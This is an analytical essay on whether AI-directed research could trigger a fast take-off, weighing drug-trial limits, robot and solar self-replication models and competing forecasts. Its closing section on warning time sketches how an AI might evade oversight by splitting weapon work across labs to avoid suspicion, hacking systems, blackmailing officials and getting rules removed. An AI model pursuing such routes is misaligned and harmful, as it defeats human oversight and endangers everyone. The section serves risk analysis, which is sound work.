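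In January 2026 Amodei added, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about AI's risks, that powerful AI could use existing robots, speed up robotics research or build its own robot fleet. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable in Less Than 10 Years* (2026) reports that he has since repeated his medical forecast for cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness in the video for Anthropic's stock offering. His 2024 essay counted the years only from when powerful AI existed.

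According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review called curing humanity's ills in that time impossible because no algorithm can skip the seven years of human testing. It also noted that Isomorphic Labs, Google's AI drug company, raised $5 billion in November 2026 but has not yet begun a human trial. "Impossible" is too strong for a single drug, since one that entered trials next year could reach patients within ten years even at the usual pace. But if that drug failed, the usual pace would leave no time to learn from the failure and try again.

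Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes research partnerships with six organizations and the company's own search for drugs, including some for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. These programs are only months old, so they can't yet show whether AI shortens the slow stages.

### How to widen each kind of limit

Nobody can hurry a process with its own duration except by changing it, so researchers look for a faster process that gives the same answer. To study how batteries age in storage, engineers heat them. Many chemical reactions roughly double in speed with every 10 degrees Celsius, so the test speeds up by a factor of about

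$$2^{\Delta T/10}$$

where $\Delta T$ is the extra temperature. At 45 degrees instead of 25, a battery ages about four times as fast, and three months can stand in for a year. The rule fails if the heat sets off a reaction that wouldn't occur at room temperature. To rule this out, somebody has to age a few batteries at the normal speed.

Doctors do something similar with surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. Kidney failure can take many years to develop, but damaged kidneys leak protein into the urine, and a drug can reduce the leak within months. American regulators already accept this measurement for provisional approval of drugs for one kidney disease. Relying on surrogate endpoints can be dangerous, though, because a drug can improve the measurement and still harm patients, as happened with drugs that steadied heartbeats but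 killed patients.

Amodei thinks that AI might double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but concedes that we might not know it by then, because the people in the trials would still be alive. He suggests that the most important missing tool may be a reliable biological measure of aging to use as a surrogate for lifespan, which a drug couldn't improve without slowing aging.

Smaller and pooled experiments relieve shortages of equipment. A plate with 1,536 tiny wells holds as many tests as 16 ordinary 96-well plates and uses far less of each chemical. In a pooled genetic screen, biologists put millions of cells in one container and switch off a different gene in each small group. After two or three weeks, they read the DNA of the surviving cells to find out which genes the cells needed. One experiment can cover all of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes in about the time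 it takes to test one. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* argues that Amodei's estimate can come true only if biologists get much better at running experiments quickly and collecting good data. Pooled screens help with both, but only for questions that biologists can study using cells in a container.

When laboratory workers are scarce, AI can direct those available. Amodei compares this to a senior scientist telling graduate students which experiments to run. A novice with a camera and an earpiece could follow instructions to do work that now requires years of training, so laboratories could hire many more people before capable robots arrived. Robots or extra shifts could keep a laboratory open at night. Staff who work 40 hours a week are present for less than a quarter of its 168 hours, so any step that needs a person every few hours moves about four times as fast with round-the-clock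 staffing.

Rules can in principle change overnight, but AI can't change them through intelligence alone. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* compares drug testing to housing in London, where builders have known how to build homes for centuries but planning rules and local opposition cause a shortage. Some rules that require waiting exist for good reasons. If a drug damages the liver after ten months, a six-month trial will miss the damage, and without a longer trial it would be discovered only after the drug went on sale.

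Miniaturized and pooled experiments, extra laboratories and extra people let more tests run at once, but they don't reduce the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Using surrogate endpoints, testing batteries at higher temperatures and speeding up reviews shorten steps without removing any. To reduce the number of steps, researchers need better reasoning or an instrument that lets them answer several questions at once. In 1983 geneticists traced Huntington's disease to one end of a chromosome, then spent ten years narrowing down the region step by step until they found the gene. With a complete human genome and cheap DNA sequencing, similar searches now often take weeks. This is why Amodei emphasizes new tools so heavily.

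### One drug, stage by stage

The times below for developing a drug for a chronic kidney disease are illustrative, but the three human trials add up to the usual seven years. In the second column, AI does all the thinking, laboratories and hospitals have plenty of equipment and staff, patients sign up quickly, and the regulator reads the results as they arrive.

| Stage | Months now | Months if shortened | What still takes time |
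|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule | 48 | 6 | Six rounds of making and testing molecules |
| Animal safety studies | 12 | 4 | Three months of dosing, then examining tissue |
| First human trial, for safety | 18 | 4 | Raising the dose in steps |
| Second trial, for signs of benefit | 27 | 8 | Six months of treatment |
| Third trial, for proof | 39 | 15 | A year of treatment |
| Regulator's review | 12 | 2 | Checking the evidence |
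| Total | 156 | 39 | |

The program takes 39 months instead of 13 years, so it is four times as fast. About 30 of those 39 months are spent waiting for cells, animals or patients to respond, so even an infinitely fast AI could save at most about nine more.

A rule change allowing provisional approval of the drug after the second trial, based on protein levels in the urine, would cut the wait to 24 months. The third trial would then take place while patients were already using the drug. This would save more time than any further improvement in thinking could.

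A better drug also shortens its own trials. To detect an average benefit of size $\delta$ when patients vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, a standard trial needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

patients in each group. A benefit of 0.2 standard deviations requires 400 per group, and one four times as large requires only 25. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that very effective ones would go through much faster. He cites the mRNA vaccines against Covid, which regulators authorized in about nine months, and considers a year from start to finish realistic for a drug. The formula supports him on recruitment. But the vaccines also had the advantage that people were catching Covid constantly, so the difference between the groups appeared within months. In a disease that destroys the kidneys over ten years, even an excellent drug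 needs time to make a visible difference.

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, however. Asimov Press distinguishes a trial's speed from its chance of success, which is about 10 percent. AI could raise the chance of success without making trials any faster. If the rate doubled to 20 percent, a company would need five attempts per approved drug instead of ten. But to predict which drugs will work in people, AI needs data from early human trials. Pfizer's chief scientific officer, Chris Boshoff, aims to double the number of promising drugs that the company can successfully test in late-stage trials, Newsroom America reports. He describes AI's contribution so far as gradual.

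A company with enough money could run its attempts in parallel. If it has 22 drugs in trials, each with an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.9^{22}$, or about 90 percent. But if all 22 act on the same protein and that protein turns out not to matter, they will all fail, and the company will have to start again with what it has learned.

At 39 months per program, ten years allows three generations of programs, each learning from the last. This fits Amodei's assumption that medicine needs only "a few tries". At today's pace, 50 years would allow almost four generations and a century almost eight. So even this very favorable schedule comes close to the lower end of his estimate only if the number of successive attempts is what limits medicine. To reach the upper end, AI would have to learn more from each generation than people do, or run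 many more projects at once.

### How fast could robots build more robots?

An industrial explosion would supply extra equipment and labor, because robots would build more robots and the laboratories they work in.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide the process into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Next, robots replace the workers, and robot factories using today's physical technology can reproduce themselves about once a year. Finally, tiny machines that build things atom by atom might double in number in days or weeks. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the natural resource limits that might prevent it.

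The figure for the last stage relies partly on comparisons with living things, such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) calls such comparisons weak evidence by themselves. Flies show that a complicated object can reproduce quickly, but they eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas a factory also has to produce steel and chips.

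Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates the second stage in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The tables show, for example, how much electricity and machinery it takes to make aluminum, and how much aluminum goes into an aircraft. Binder assumes that robots and chips replace all human labor and that all output is reinvested, then calculates how fast the system could grow with 2017 production methods. In his model, output doubles in about a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included.

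Today's economy grows much more slowly because a new factory is useless without workers, so people consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder finds that an automated economy would still double every 20 months if it reinvested only half of its output. A $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labor around the clock pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. Even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth.

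Binder also considers a case where AI can never do one task in 20. Everyone freed from the other tasks could move to that one, so output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. In a similar case, Jones and Tonetti's model gave only a 3.6-fold rise. That figure matches the result if the amount of work on the remaining tasks stays the same, whereas Binder multiplies it by 20. His version would require retraining nearly everyone, but AI instructors may make that more feasible than it sounds.

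All of this assumes robots that can do the work. Binder reports that in 2026 AI-controlled robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. A child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree cost about $13,500, and Tesla was reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. He argues that robot bodies are already good enough and only a capable controller is missing. His evidence is that people have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery. But repairing a chipmaking machine is much harder than folding laundry, and nobody has yet shown a robot that can take over a factory worker's whole job in an unfamiliar plant.

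Robots are also scarce. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that robot output doubles about every three years on average, though the rate varies widely by type. The main bottleneck is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts a motor's fast spin into a joint's slow, strong movement. Existing suppliers could support about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times current output, which implies that companies now make about 17,000 a year. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise, but output can't grow much faster than the current trend until new factories open.

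### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder's yearly doubling assumes existing technology. To find out how much faster the doubling could be with better technology, he designed a solar power system for a world with abundant robot labor in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4 Cheap Power* (2026). Epoch AI knows of no other public analysis that estimates how quickly a specific technology could spread under explicit assumptions about AI.

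The calculation starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a system takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If all the energy it produces goes into building more systems, the growth rate $\lambda$ can't exceed one divided by the payback time. Today's solar panels need about a year, mainly because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for decades. Binder's panel only has to last one year. It is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimeter thick that weighs about 100 grams per square meter. Robots unroll it and staple it to the ground.

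The factories take energy to build as well. When growth is fast, most factories are new and have made little so far, so each panel carries a larger share of their cost. This gives

$$K\lambda^2 + D\lambda = 1, \qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the payback time without factories, in days, and $K$ measures the energy tied up in factories and machines. For a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometers, $D$ is 10.4 and $K$ is 154. Growth is then 5.4 percent a day, and the system doubles in 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise this to 16 days:

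| Design | Payback without factories | Doubling time | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, daytime only | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, daytime only | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Even if transport added another 12 days at every link in the supply chain, the shortest doubling times would be between about ten days and a month.

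These are limits on how fast the energy supply could grow. The design assumes decades of engineering progress. It relies on perovskite cells, a cheap thin-film alternative to silicon that no one yet makes at large scale. Its batteries use a catalyst that has lasted hundreds of hours in tests but would have to last a year. An AI might invent a better catalyst in an afternoon, but it would have to test it for a year or rely on an accelerated test. The research loop therefore has to finish some of its slowest work before this kind of growth can begin.

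Such growth also couldn't last. Building around 100 terawatts of these panels, about five times the world's present power use, would exhaust known reserves of iodine and cesium. Binder thinks that seawater could supply iodine and that designs without cesium should be possible. Even with unlimited materials, a system that started at the size of today's world energy supply and doubled every 16 days would cover all the land on Earth in less than five months.

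### Supply chains, permits and the first doublings

Even if the power supply doubled in weeks, the whole economy would take longer to double. In a version of Binder's model where existing kinds of factories run at emergency capacity, output doubles about every seven months. Free energy would shorten this only to five and a half months, because machine tools and steel would then become the bottleneck. He expects that better technology could speed up mining and smelting too, but is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, whose supply chains are much longer and harder to analyze from basic physics.

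Present automation is much more modest. The US Department of Energy's *Success Story—Putting Solar Energy Installation on Autopilot* describes a system that halves the time needed to install solar panels and the frames that turn them toward the sun. This is useful, but it speeds up only one phase of construction and doesn't shorten the wait for permits or a grid connection, which can take years.

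A permit that takes a year would delay the first solar farm by a year, but it need not delay later ones if officials approve a large area in advance. If the same few officials had to approve each farm separately, they would soon limit the speed of the whole expansion. Binder accepts that regulation will slow the expansion but doubts that it can stop it, since a state or country that allowed automated industry would soon be far richer than its neighbors. This argument shows that some government would probably allow it eventually, but not that any would do so in the first few years.

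An Effective Altruism Forum member who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected more broadly that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely one is. The tables describe what industries need from each other, not whether governments and voters will allow all of the output to go into more machines.

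The first doublings affect take-off speed more than the final growth rate does. Binder's simulation starts with today's factories, almost no robots and a shortage of machine tools. In the simulation, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production grows from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, at least 20 times what present gearbox suppliers could support. Prices of physical goods rise for a while, and factories may hire more people.

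During a three-year take-off, the total supply of power and machinery would probably less than double. Laboratories could grow faster than that, because rich countries spend only about 3 percent of their output on research, and investors could outbid other buyers for equipment. The number of self-driving laboratories could double without a doubling of the electricity supply, but the expansion would be limited by the supply of robots, instruments and engineers to install them.

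## The case for and against a fast take-off driven by research loops

Slow experiments and scarce equipment would delay AI-directed research, but many forecasters expect the delay to be too short to prevent a fast take-off. Their argument has five premises:

1. AI systems take over AI research.
2. They create AI that is far more capable than the best human experts.
3. This AI also far outperforms human experts in the physical sciences and engineering.
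4. Experiments do not hold it back for long.
5. Its results soon give someone, or the AI itself, much more power in the world.

Each premise depends on the ones before it. Someone who gives each an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together a 33 percent chance. At 90 percent each, the chance is 59 percent. The chance of a fast take-off is higher than this product, because a take-off could also happen in other ways, such as through robots and factories without a burst of software progress.

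The prediction that AI research will be automated has strong support inside the industry. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark (2026) estimates a more than 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he sees this research up close but also has a stake in it. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan takes such forecasts seriously, but in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) he distinguishes two things they could mean. An AI might generate thousands of small changes to a training recipe and keep the ones that work, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search". Or it might replace the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. A company could announce a self-improving AI in either case, but only the second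 gives much reason to expect AI far beyond human experts.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, denies that automating AI research is enough to produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Narayanan similarly argued that AI is best at tasks whose results software can check, such as making a model faster, and that nobody knows how to check creativity. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. He spoke before OpenAI's results of October 2026, so "a few" is now too low, but those results still fit his argument because software can check mathematics too.

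Some experts at the Georgetown workshop warned that an AI system that is superb at AI research might still be a poor chemist. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raise a more basic problem in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, and for only one of the five most important. The most important task was handling toxic materials safely. This is good evidence that AI would need someone to do physical work, which technicians could do at first. It is weaker evidence that AI would lack scientific skill, because Erdil and Barnett also judged that planning a study takes more than abstract reasoning, and AI agents already plan experiments.

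Kelly and Trammell question how quickly AI could get through its experiments, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would need far fewer experiments than people do. The economist Robin Hanson doubts that one project could use its results to gain power over everyone else, and Narayanan doubts that society will change quickly however good the results are.

AI researchers as a group are undecided about a fast take-off. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a large survey about the period after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimate was a 20 percent chance of explosive technological progress within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. The answers had barely changed since 2016.

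### MacAskill and Moorhouse's model

The most explicit version of the argument is in the notes to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where MacAskill and Moorhouse use an equation from growth economics:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \alpha\, S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $\dot A/A$ is its growth rate, $S$ is research effort and $\alpha$ is a constant. The exponents $\lambda$ and $\beta$ represent two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, which economists call stepping on toes. With $\lambda = 0.75$, a hundred times the effort makes progress only about 32 times as fast. Researchers also find the easy ideas first, which economists call fishing out. With $\beta = 2.4$, each doubling of the level of technology cuts the growth rate from the same effort to about a fifth.

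If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology settles into a growth rate of

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda\, g_S}{\beta} = \frac{0.75 \times 4\%}{2.4} = 1.25\%$$

A century of progress in a decade means growing ten times as fast, at 12.5 percent a year. Research effort would have to jump about 21.5-fold at the start and then grow by 40 percent a year for ten years:

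$$10^{1/0.75} \times 1.4^{10} \approx 21.5 \times 29 \approx 620$$

Without the jump, effort would have to roughly double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold in total.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more than this. They estimate that AI research effort now grows 25-fold a year, because models become ten times as efficient and companies have 2.5 times as many chips to run them on. Their conservative scenario starts when AI does as much research as all human scientists. It assumes that training runs can't get any bigger and that there is no software feedback loop, but that efficiency still grows 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles. Effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. With that growth, the equation gives more than 300 years of progress.

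This scenario assumes that research consists entirely of thinking. To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required growth in research effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Ten-million-fold growth would still be a thousand times what is required.

They base the tenfold allowance on a formula that combines thinking, $C$, with physical labor and equipment, $P$:

$$S = C^{0.7} P^{0.3}$$

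The 0.7 comes from labor's share of American research spending. If $P$ stays fixed, thinking has to jump 80-fold at the start and then grow by 57 percent a year, for a total increase of about 7,400-fold. This is 12 times the earlier figure of 620, so a tenfold allowance is roughly correct if the formula is correct.

But the formula has no ceiling, because enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. It is the case $\rho = 0$ of the constant-elasticity formula, and research has a ceiling whenever $\rho$ is negative. The table keeps the rest of the conservative scenario and replaces the formula with $S = (0.7\,C^{\rho} + 0.3\,P^{\rho})^{1/\rho}$. It shows how many years of ordinary progress would happen in ten years:

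| Value of $\rho$ | Physical resources stay the same | Physical resources grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| No physical input needed | 279 | 279 |
| 0 | 171 | 186 |
| −0.2 | 73 | 106 |
| −0.5 | 30 | 55 |
| −1 | 18 | 36 |

The top row is slightly below MacAskill and Moorhouse's 300 because it assumes continuous growth instead of yearly steps.

A century of progress in a decade therefore requires a $\rho$ close to zero, and if $\rho$ is −0.2 it also requires many more laboratories. At −0.5, even unlimited thinking from the first day would raise progress in the same laboratories only from 30 years to 35. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for AI in the physical sciences, and the median of about −1 that Jones cites may not apply because it comes from teams of people. Still, even the lowest figure in the table, 18 years of progress in ten, is almost twice the usual pace.

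MacAskill and Moorhouse also consider the limit set by experiments that must be run one after another, in a note they credit to Trammell. If this limit makes progress grow only with the logarithm of effort, ten million times the effort raises growth from 1.5 to about 20 percent a year. That is still 13 times as fast, but the calculation leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They concede that when this is included, "the case no longer seems clear".

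Their other defense is that fast fields can make up for slow ones in the average. If four of ten equally important fields didn't speed up at all, the other six would have to go 16 times as fast for the average speed-up to be tenfold. Mathematics and computer science might manage that. But a field that speeds up can become a smaller part of the economy. Farming became much more productive during the last century and now accounts for less than 1 percent of American output. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this complicates the calculation.

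A high average also doesn't mean that any particular machine will be ready. Excellent software won't get a spacecraft off the ground if its engine still needs two years of tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a lag of a few years between research and technology would only delay the century of progress. But in a three-year take-off, such a lag could take up the whole period.

### Could one project outrun the world?

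While MacAskill and Moorhouse model the world's combined research effort, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could overtake everyone else. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that improves its own design can use each improvement to find the next. Hanson replied that innovation consists mostly of small advances spread across the economy. He argued that a project buys or borrows most of its tools and ideas from others, and that others can buy or copy what it develops.

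Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. The team's inventions, which included the mouse, eventually helped almost everyone, but the team never outgrew the rest of the computer industry. According to *Superintelligence 6*, much of the debate was about how soon an AI project would supply most of its own inputs, and whether it could grow explosively before then. The guide adds that many projects attract more money and talent without coming close to the capacity of the rest of the world.

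A project with 1 percent of everyone else's combined research capacity has to double its capacity relative to theirs almost seven times to match them. If it doubles every month, this takes about seven months, and rivals may not catch up in time. If it doubles every year, they have about seven years to copy its methods or hire its staff. Yudkowsky's view is more plausible for software, because a company can improve its models in secret on its own computers. Hanson's is more plausible for work that depends on laboratories and factories, because no company makes all its own instruments, chemicals and chips.

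The situation in 2026 looks more like Hanson's. Senior figures from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement, reproduced in Clark's newsletter, Import AI, saying that the world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If several companies automate it at about the same time, none will start far ahead. But a lead of three months would still be large if progress doubled every month.

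### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, but over decades. They call this view "AI as normal technology". New methods first have to become useful products, then people start using them, and finally organizations reorganize around them. AI as Normal Technology illustrates the last stage with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric one and gained little. They took about 40 years to work out that electric power could go wherever it was needed, which let them rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line.

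Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that research loops will probably be slow when the experiments can harm people. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes their argument at length. They contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which also improved by trial and error but took more than two decades. Developers could not safely put many more cars on the road until the previous version had proved safe. Drug tests and experiments with economic policy can also harm people, so the same limit applies to them. Narayanan and Kapoor think societies probably won't allow such experiments to expand quickly, and shouldn't.

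The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the 20 years reflect how poorly today's AI learns from experience. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would not need so many trips. This is a good answer about learning but not about proof. Suppose a car must show that it kills fewer people than human drivers do, and that human drivers have one fatal crash per 80 million miles. If $p$ is the chance of a fatal crash per mile, then the number of miles without one that would establish this with 95 percent confidence is

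$$n \approx \frac{3}{p} = 240 \text{ million}$$

A brilliant driver needs as many test miles as a mediocre one. Ten times as many cars would finish the test in a tenth of the time but would expose ten times as many people at once to a car that might be dangerous.

The two sides also disagree about how fast people adopt AI. Narayanan and Kapoor note that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. It argues that the boldest users set the pace, and that the most important ones are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Both sets of figures fit a slow transformation of the economy, since doctors can ask a chatbot for advice without reorganizing their hospitals. But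 an AI company can reorganize its own research even if hospitals are slow to change.

In his 2026 talk, Narayanan says the framework applies unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, and he accepts that companies might achieve this soon. But he denies that it would automatically lead to humanlike AI, a transformed economy or superintelligence, because each faces separate obstacles. New treatments, for example, would still have to go through clinical trials. He also says today's models are already good enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, so better models would not remove the main delay.

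His weakest argument concerns the limits of intelligence. He is right that no AI could forecast the exact weather a year ahead, but he adds that a surprising number of tasks are similar and that people are already near the limit. The success of superforecasters and recent progress in mathematics count against this. AI also wouldn't have to be better at everything for a take-off to happen, since being much better at designing batteries, weapons or robots would be enough.

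### Broad automation before research

Erdil and Barnett expect economic growth to accelerate greatly, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, but not mainly because of research. They estimate that research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9 percent annual growth in American labor productivity between 1988 and 2022, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from more and better equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor, so AI that can do ordinary work has a far bigger market than AI that can only do research.

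They expect AI to take over much ordinary work before it can do all of a researcher's job, because research also requires physical skill, long projects and cooperation with other people. By the time science accelerates sharply, several waves of automation will already have put many people out of work. The take-off would then be obvious to everyone, which would affect how governments respond.

Erdil and Barnett's accounts of past growth don't rule out a large effect from research. If research adds 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth and AI makes research ten times as productive, it would add 4 points, and productivity would grow by 5.5 percent a year instead of 1.9. Erdil and Barnett agree that fully automated research would add at least a few points. They dispute only whether it would be the most valuable use of AI.

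The prediction that AI will change other work before it changes research now looks doubtful for research done on computers. Programming and AI research are among the first kinds of work that AI has changed, partly because AI companies pay high salaries for this work and face few regulations. The prediction has been more accurate for laboratory science. The most economically valuable use of AI also need not be the most dangerous. A new weapon, for example, might add almost nothing to national output and still change who governs a country.

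Erdil and Barnett also called an explosion driven by software alone unlikely, because research would run short of computing power. In July 2026, however, Epoch AI found it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research, and did not think the known bottlenecks were clearly strong enough to prevent this.

### Nanotechnology in a year or two?

Epoch AI criticizes a forecast by Cotra that a large population of superhuman AI agents would, "a year or two into this process", probably develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. It objects that the forecast depends on how hard these technologies are to develop, which almost nobody has tried to estimate. Even for the same developer, some technologies are much harder to make than others, as a nuclear weapon is compared with an ax.

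Cotra explained her reasons in an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. She expects that in the early 2030s AI will surpass the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely by computer. Such AI could have people build robots for it. Within a year or two, the AI and robots might be making more of themselves without human labor by gathering raw materials, running chip factories and repairing the machines. She stresses that she is very unsure how hard this would be, but finds progress in robotics encouraging.

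Informed people disagree widely about how much AI will speed up economic growth. Some expect it to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, and others expect growth to peak at more than 1,000 percent a year. In the interview, Cotra attributes this disagreement to the different periods of history they look at. Skeptics look at the last 150 years, when growth in the richest countries stayed near 2 percent a year even as electricity, television and computers arrived. Believers look at the last 10,000 years, over which growth sped up. It was perhaps 0.1 percent a year in 3000 BC, and it rose as larger populations produced more ideas, which made it possible to feed more people. If AI and robots can make more of themselves, that feedback could resume.

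Each side also has an explanation for the other's mistake. Skeptics say people have predicted a revolution from one new technology after another. Believers say the bottlenecks skeptics cite might keep growth below 1,000 percent but would not hold it at 2 percent. Neither argument helps estimate how many experiments it would take to develop a molecular machine.

Epoch AI suggests estimating AI's effect on technological development in three steps. Researchers would choose and precisely define a technology, such as a probe that lands in another star system and builds copies of itself from local materials. They would then state their assumptions about AI, including how many AI workers there are, how fast they think and what machines they control. Finally, they would estimate how long development would take or what resources it would need. Varying the assumptions would show whether faster thinking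 matters more than, for example, additional robots.

Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain by citing successful predictions. For example, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples because they worked. They also support only part of the proposal. Tsiolkovsky could use his equation to show that a rocket could reach space, but not to work out when one would.

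Another objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI replies that researchers can start by considering a billion AIs that match top human experts. If these AIs could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the debate could focus on which additional abilities would make the difference.

The 39-month schedule for a kidney drug is a small example of such an estimate. A schedule for nanotechnology would have to list the instruments that don't exist yet and the tests that depend on each other. Two years is enough time for about 100 week-long tests in a row, but only eight three-month tests. Cotra's forecast could hold if each test takes a week, but would probably fail if each takes three months.

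The main positions differ as follows:

| Position | What it expects | Over what time | The premise on which it turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | A century of technological progress | Ten years after AI matches human research effort | Thinking can largely make up for scarce experiments |
| Cotra | Nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft | A year or two after superhuman AI takes over research | These inventions need few slow steps in a row |
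| Yudkowsky | One AI project overtakes the world | Possibly weeks or less | The project can improve itself with little outside help |
| Hanson | Many projects advance together | No sudden lead for any one project | Each project depends on tools and ideas from the others |
| AI Futures Project | Self-improving AI that overcomes most present limits | Starting 2 to 10 years after 2025 | AI learns to learn from far less data, and key institutions adopt it quickly |
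| Erdil and Barnett | Explosive growth after widespread job losses | Several years to decades | Research is harder to automate than most other work |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution | Decades | Organizations and laws adapt slowly |

### Warning time and existential risk

Physical experiments could make a dangerous take-off easier to notice and stop. Outsiders can see little of an AI improving its own software in a data center, but an AI developing a new weapon has to order materials, book instruments and have people or robots carry out the work, often for months. Suppliers can refuse orders, laboratory owners can cancel bookings, and regulators can close sites. If the weapon requires 40 consecutive week-long rounds of tests, they have about nine months to act.

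Nine months is a short time for a government, and other crises would probably be happening during it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis happening ten times faster, over 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. AI advisers could help leaders understand events faster, but parliaments would still have to meet and allies would still have to agree.

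People might also see the experiments and not recognize the danger. A robot that tests catalysts for a fuel might use the same equipment and chemicals as one that tests parts of a weapon. Nobody can think carefully about each reaction in a campaign of 36,000. An AI could also divide the work among laboratories in several countries, so that no single order looked suspicious. And since most AI-directed research would be useful, a laboratory that investigated every oddity would fall behind its competitors.

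One safeguard would be to require that a person understand the purpose of each round of research before the next one starts. If a round takes a week, a day of review makes the loop about 14 percent slower. If a round takes a minute, the same review makes it more than a thousand times slower. Human oversight would therefore cause little delay in many laboratories but a very long one in AI research, where it may be needed most. Reviewing software experiments in batches rather than one at a time would shorten the delay but miss more problems.

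Some proposals try to gain time before AI reaches the laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Otherwise, governments might treat each small advance as unremarkable. The statement in Import AI calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools would have to work on software, which cannot be controlled by inspecting shipments as chemicals can.

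All of these warnings come too late if an AI can gain decisive power without inventing anything physical. It might break into computer systems, make or steal large sums of money, and persuade or blackmail officials. The AI Futures Project counts governments and armed forces among the most important users of AI, and reports that 51 percent of government employees in one survey used it daily or several times a week. It expects that a superintelligent AI could influence officials to remove rules that slow it down. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are likely to try to seize power using AI before an AI tries to seize it for itself, because a president or company head already has staff, money and legal authority.

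This kind of influence has limits. Other governments and companies would also have capable AI, and could use it to find intrusions and expose manipulation. Narayanan argues that laws can keep AI systems from owning companies or making important decisions alone, and that societies should not treat such a transfer of power as inevitable. An AI without robots would also depend on people to run power plants and replace broken chips. If it killed everyone, it would soon shut down too, so human extinction would normally have to come after machines could do this work.

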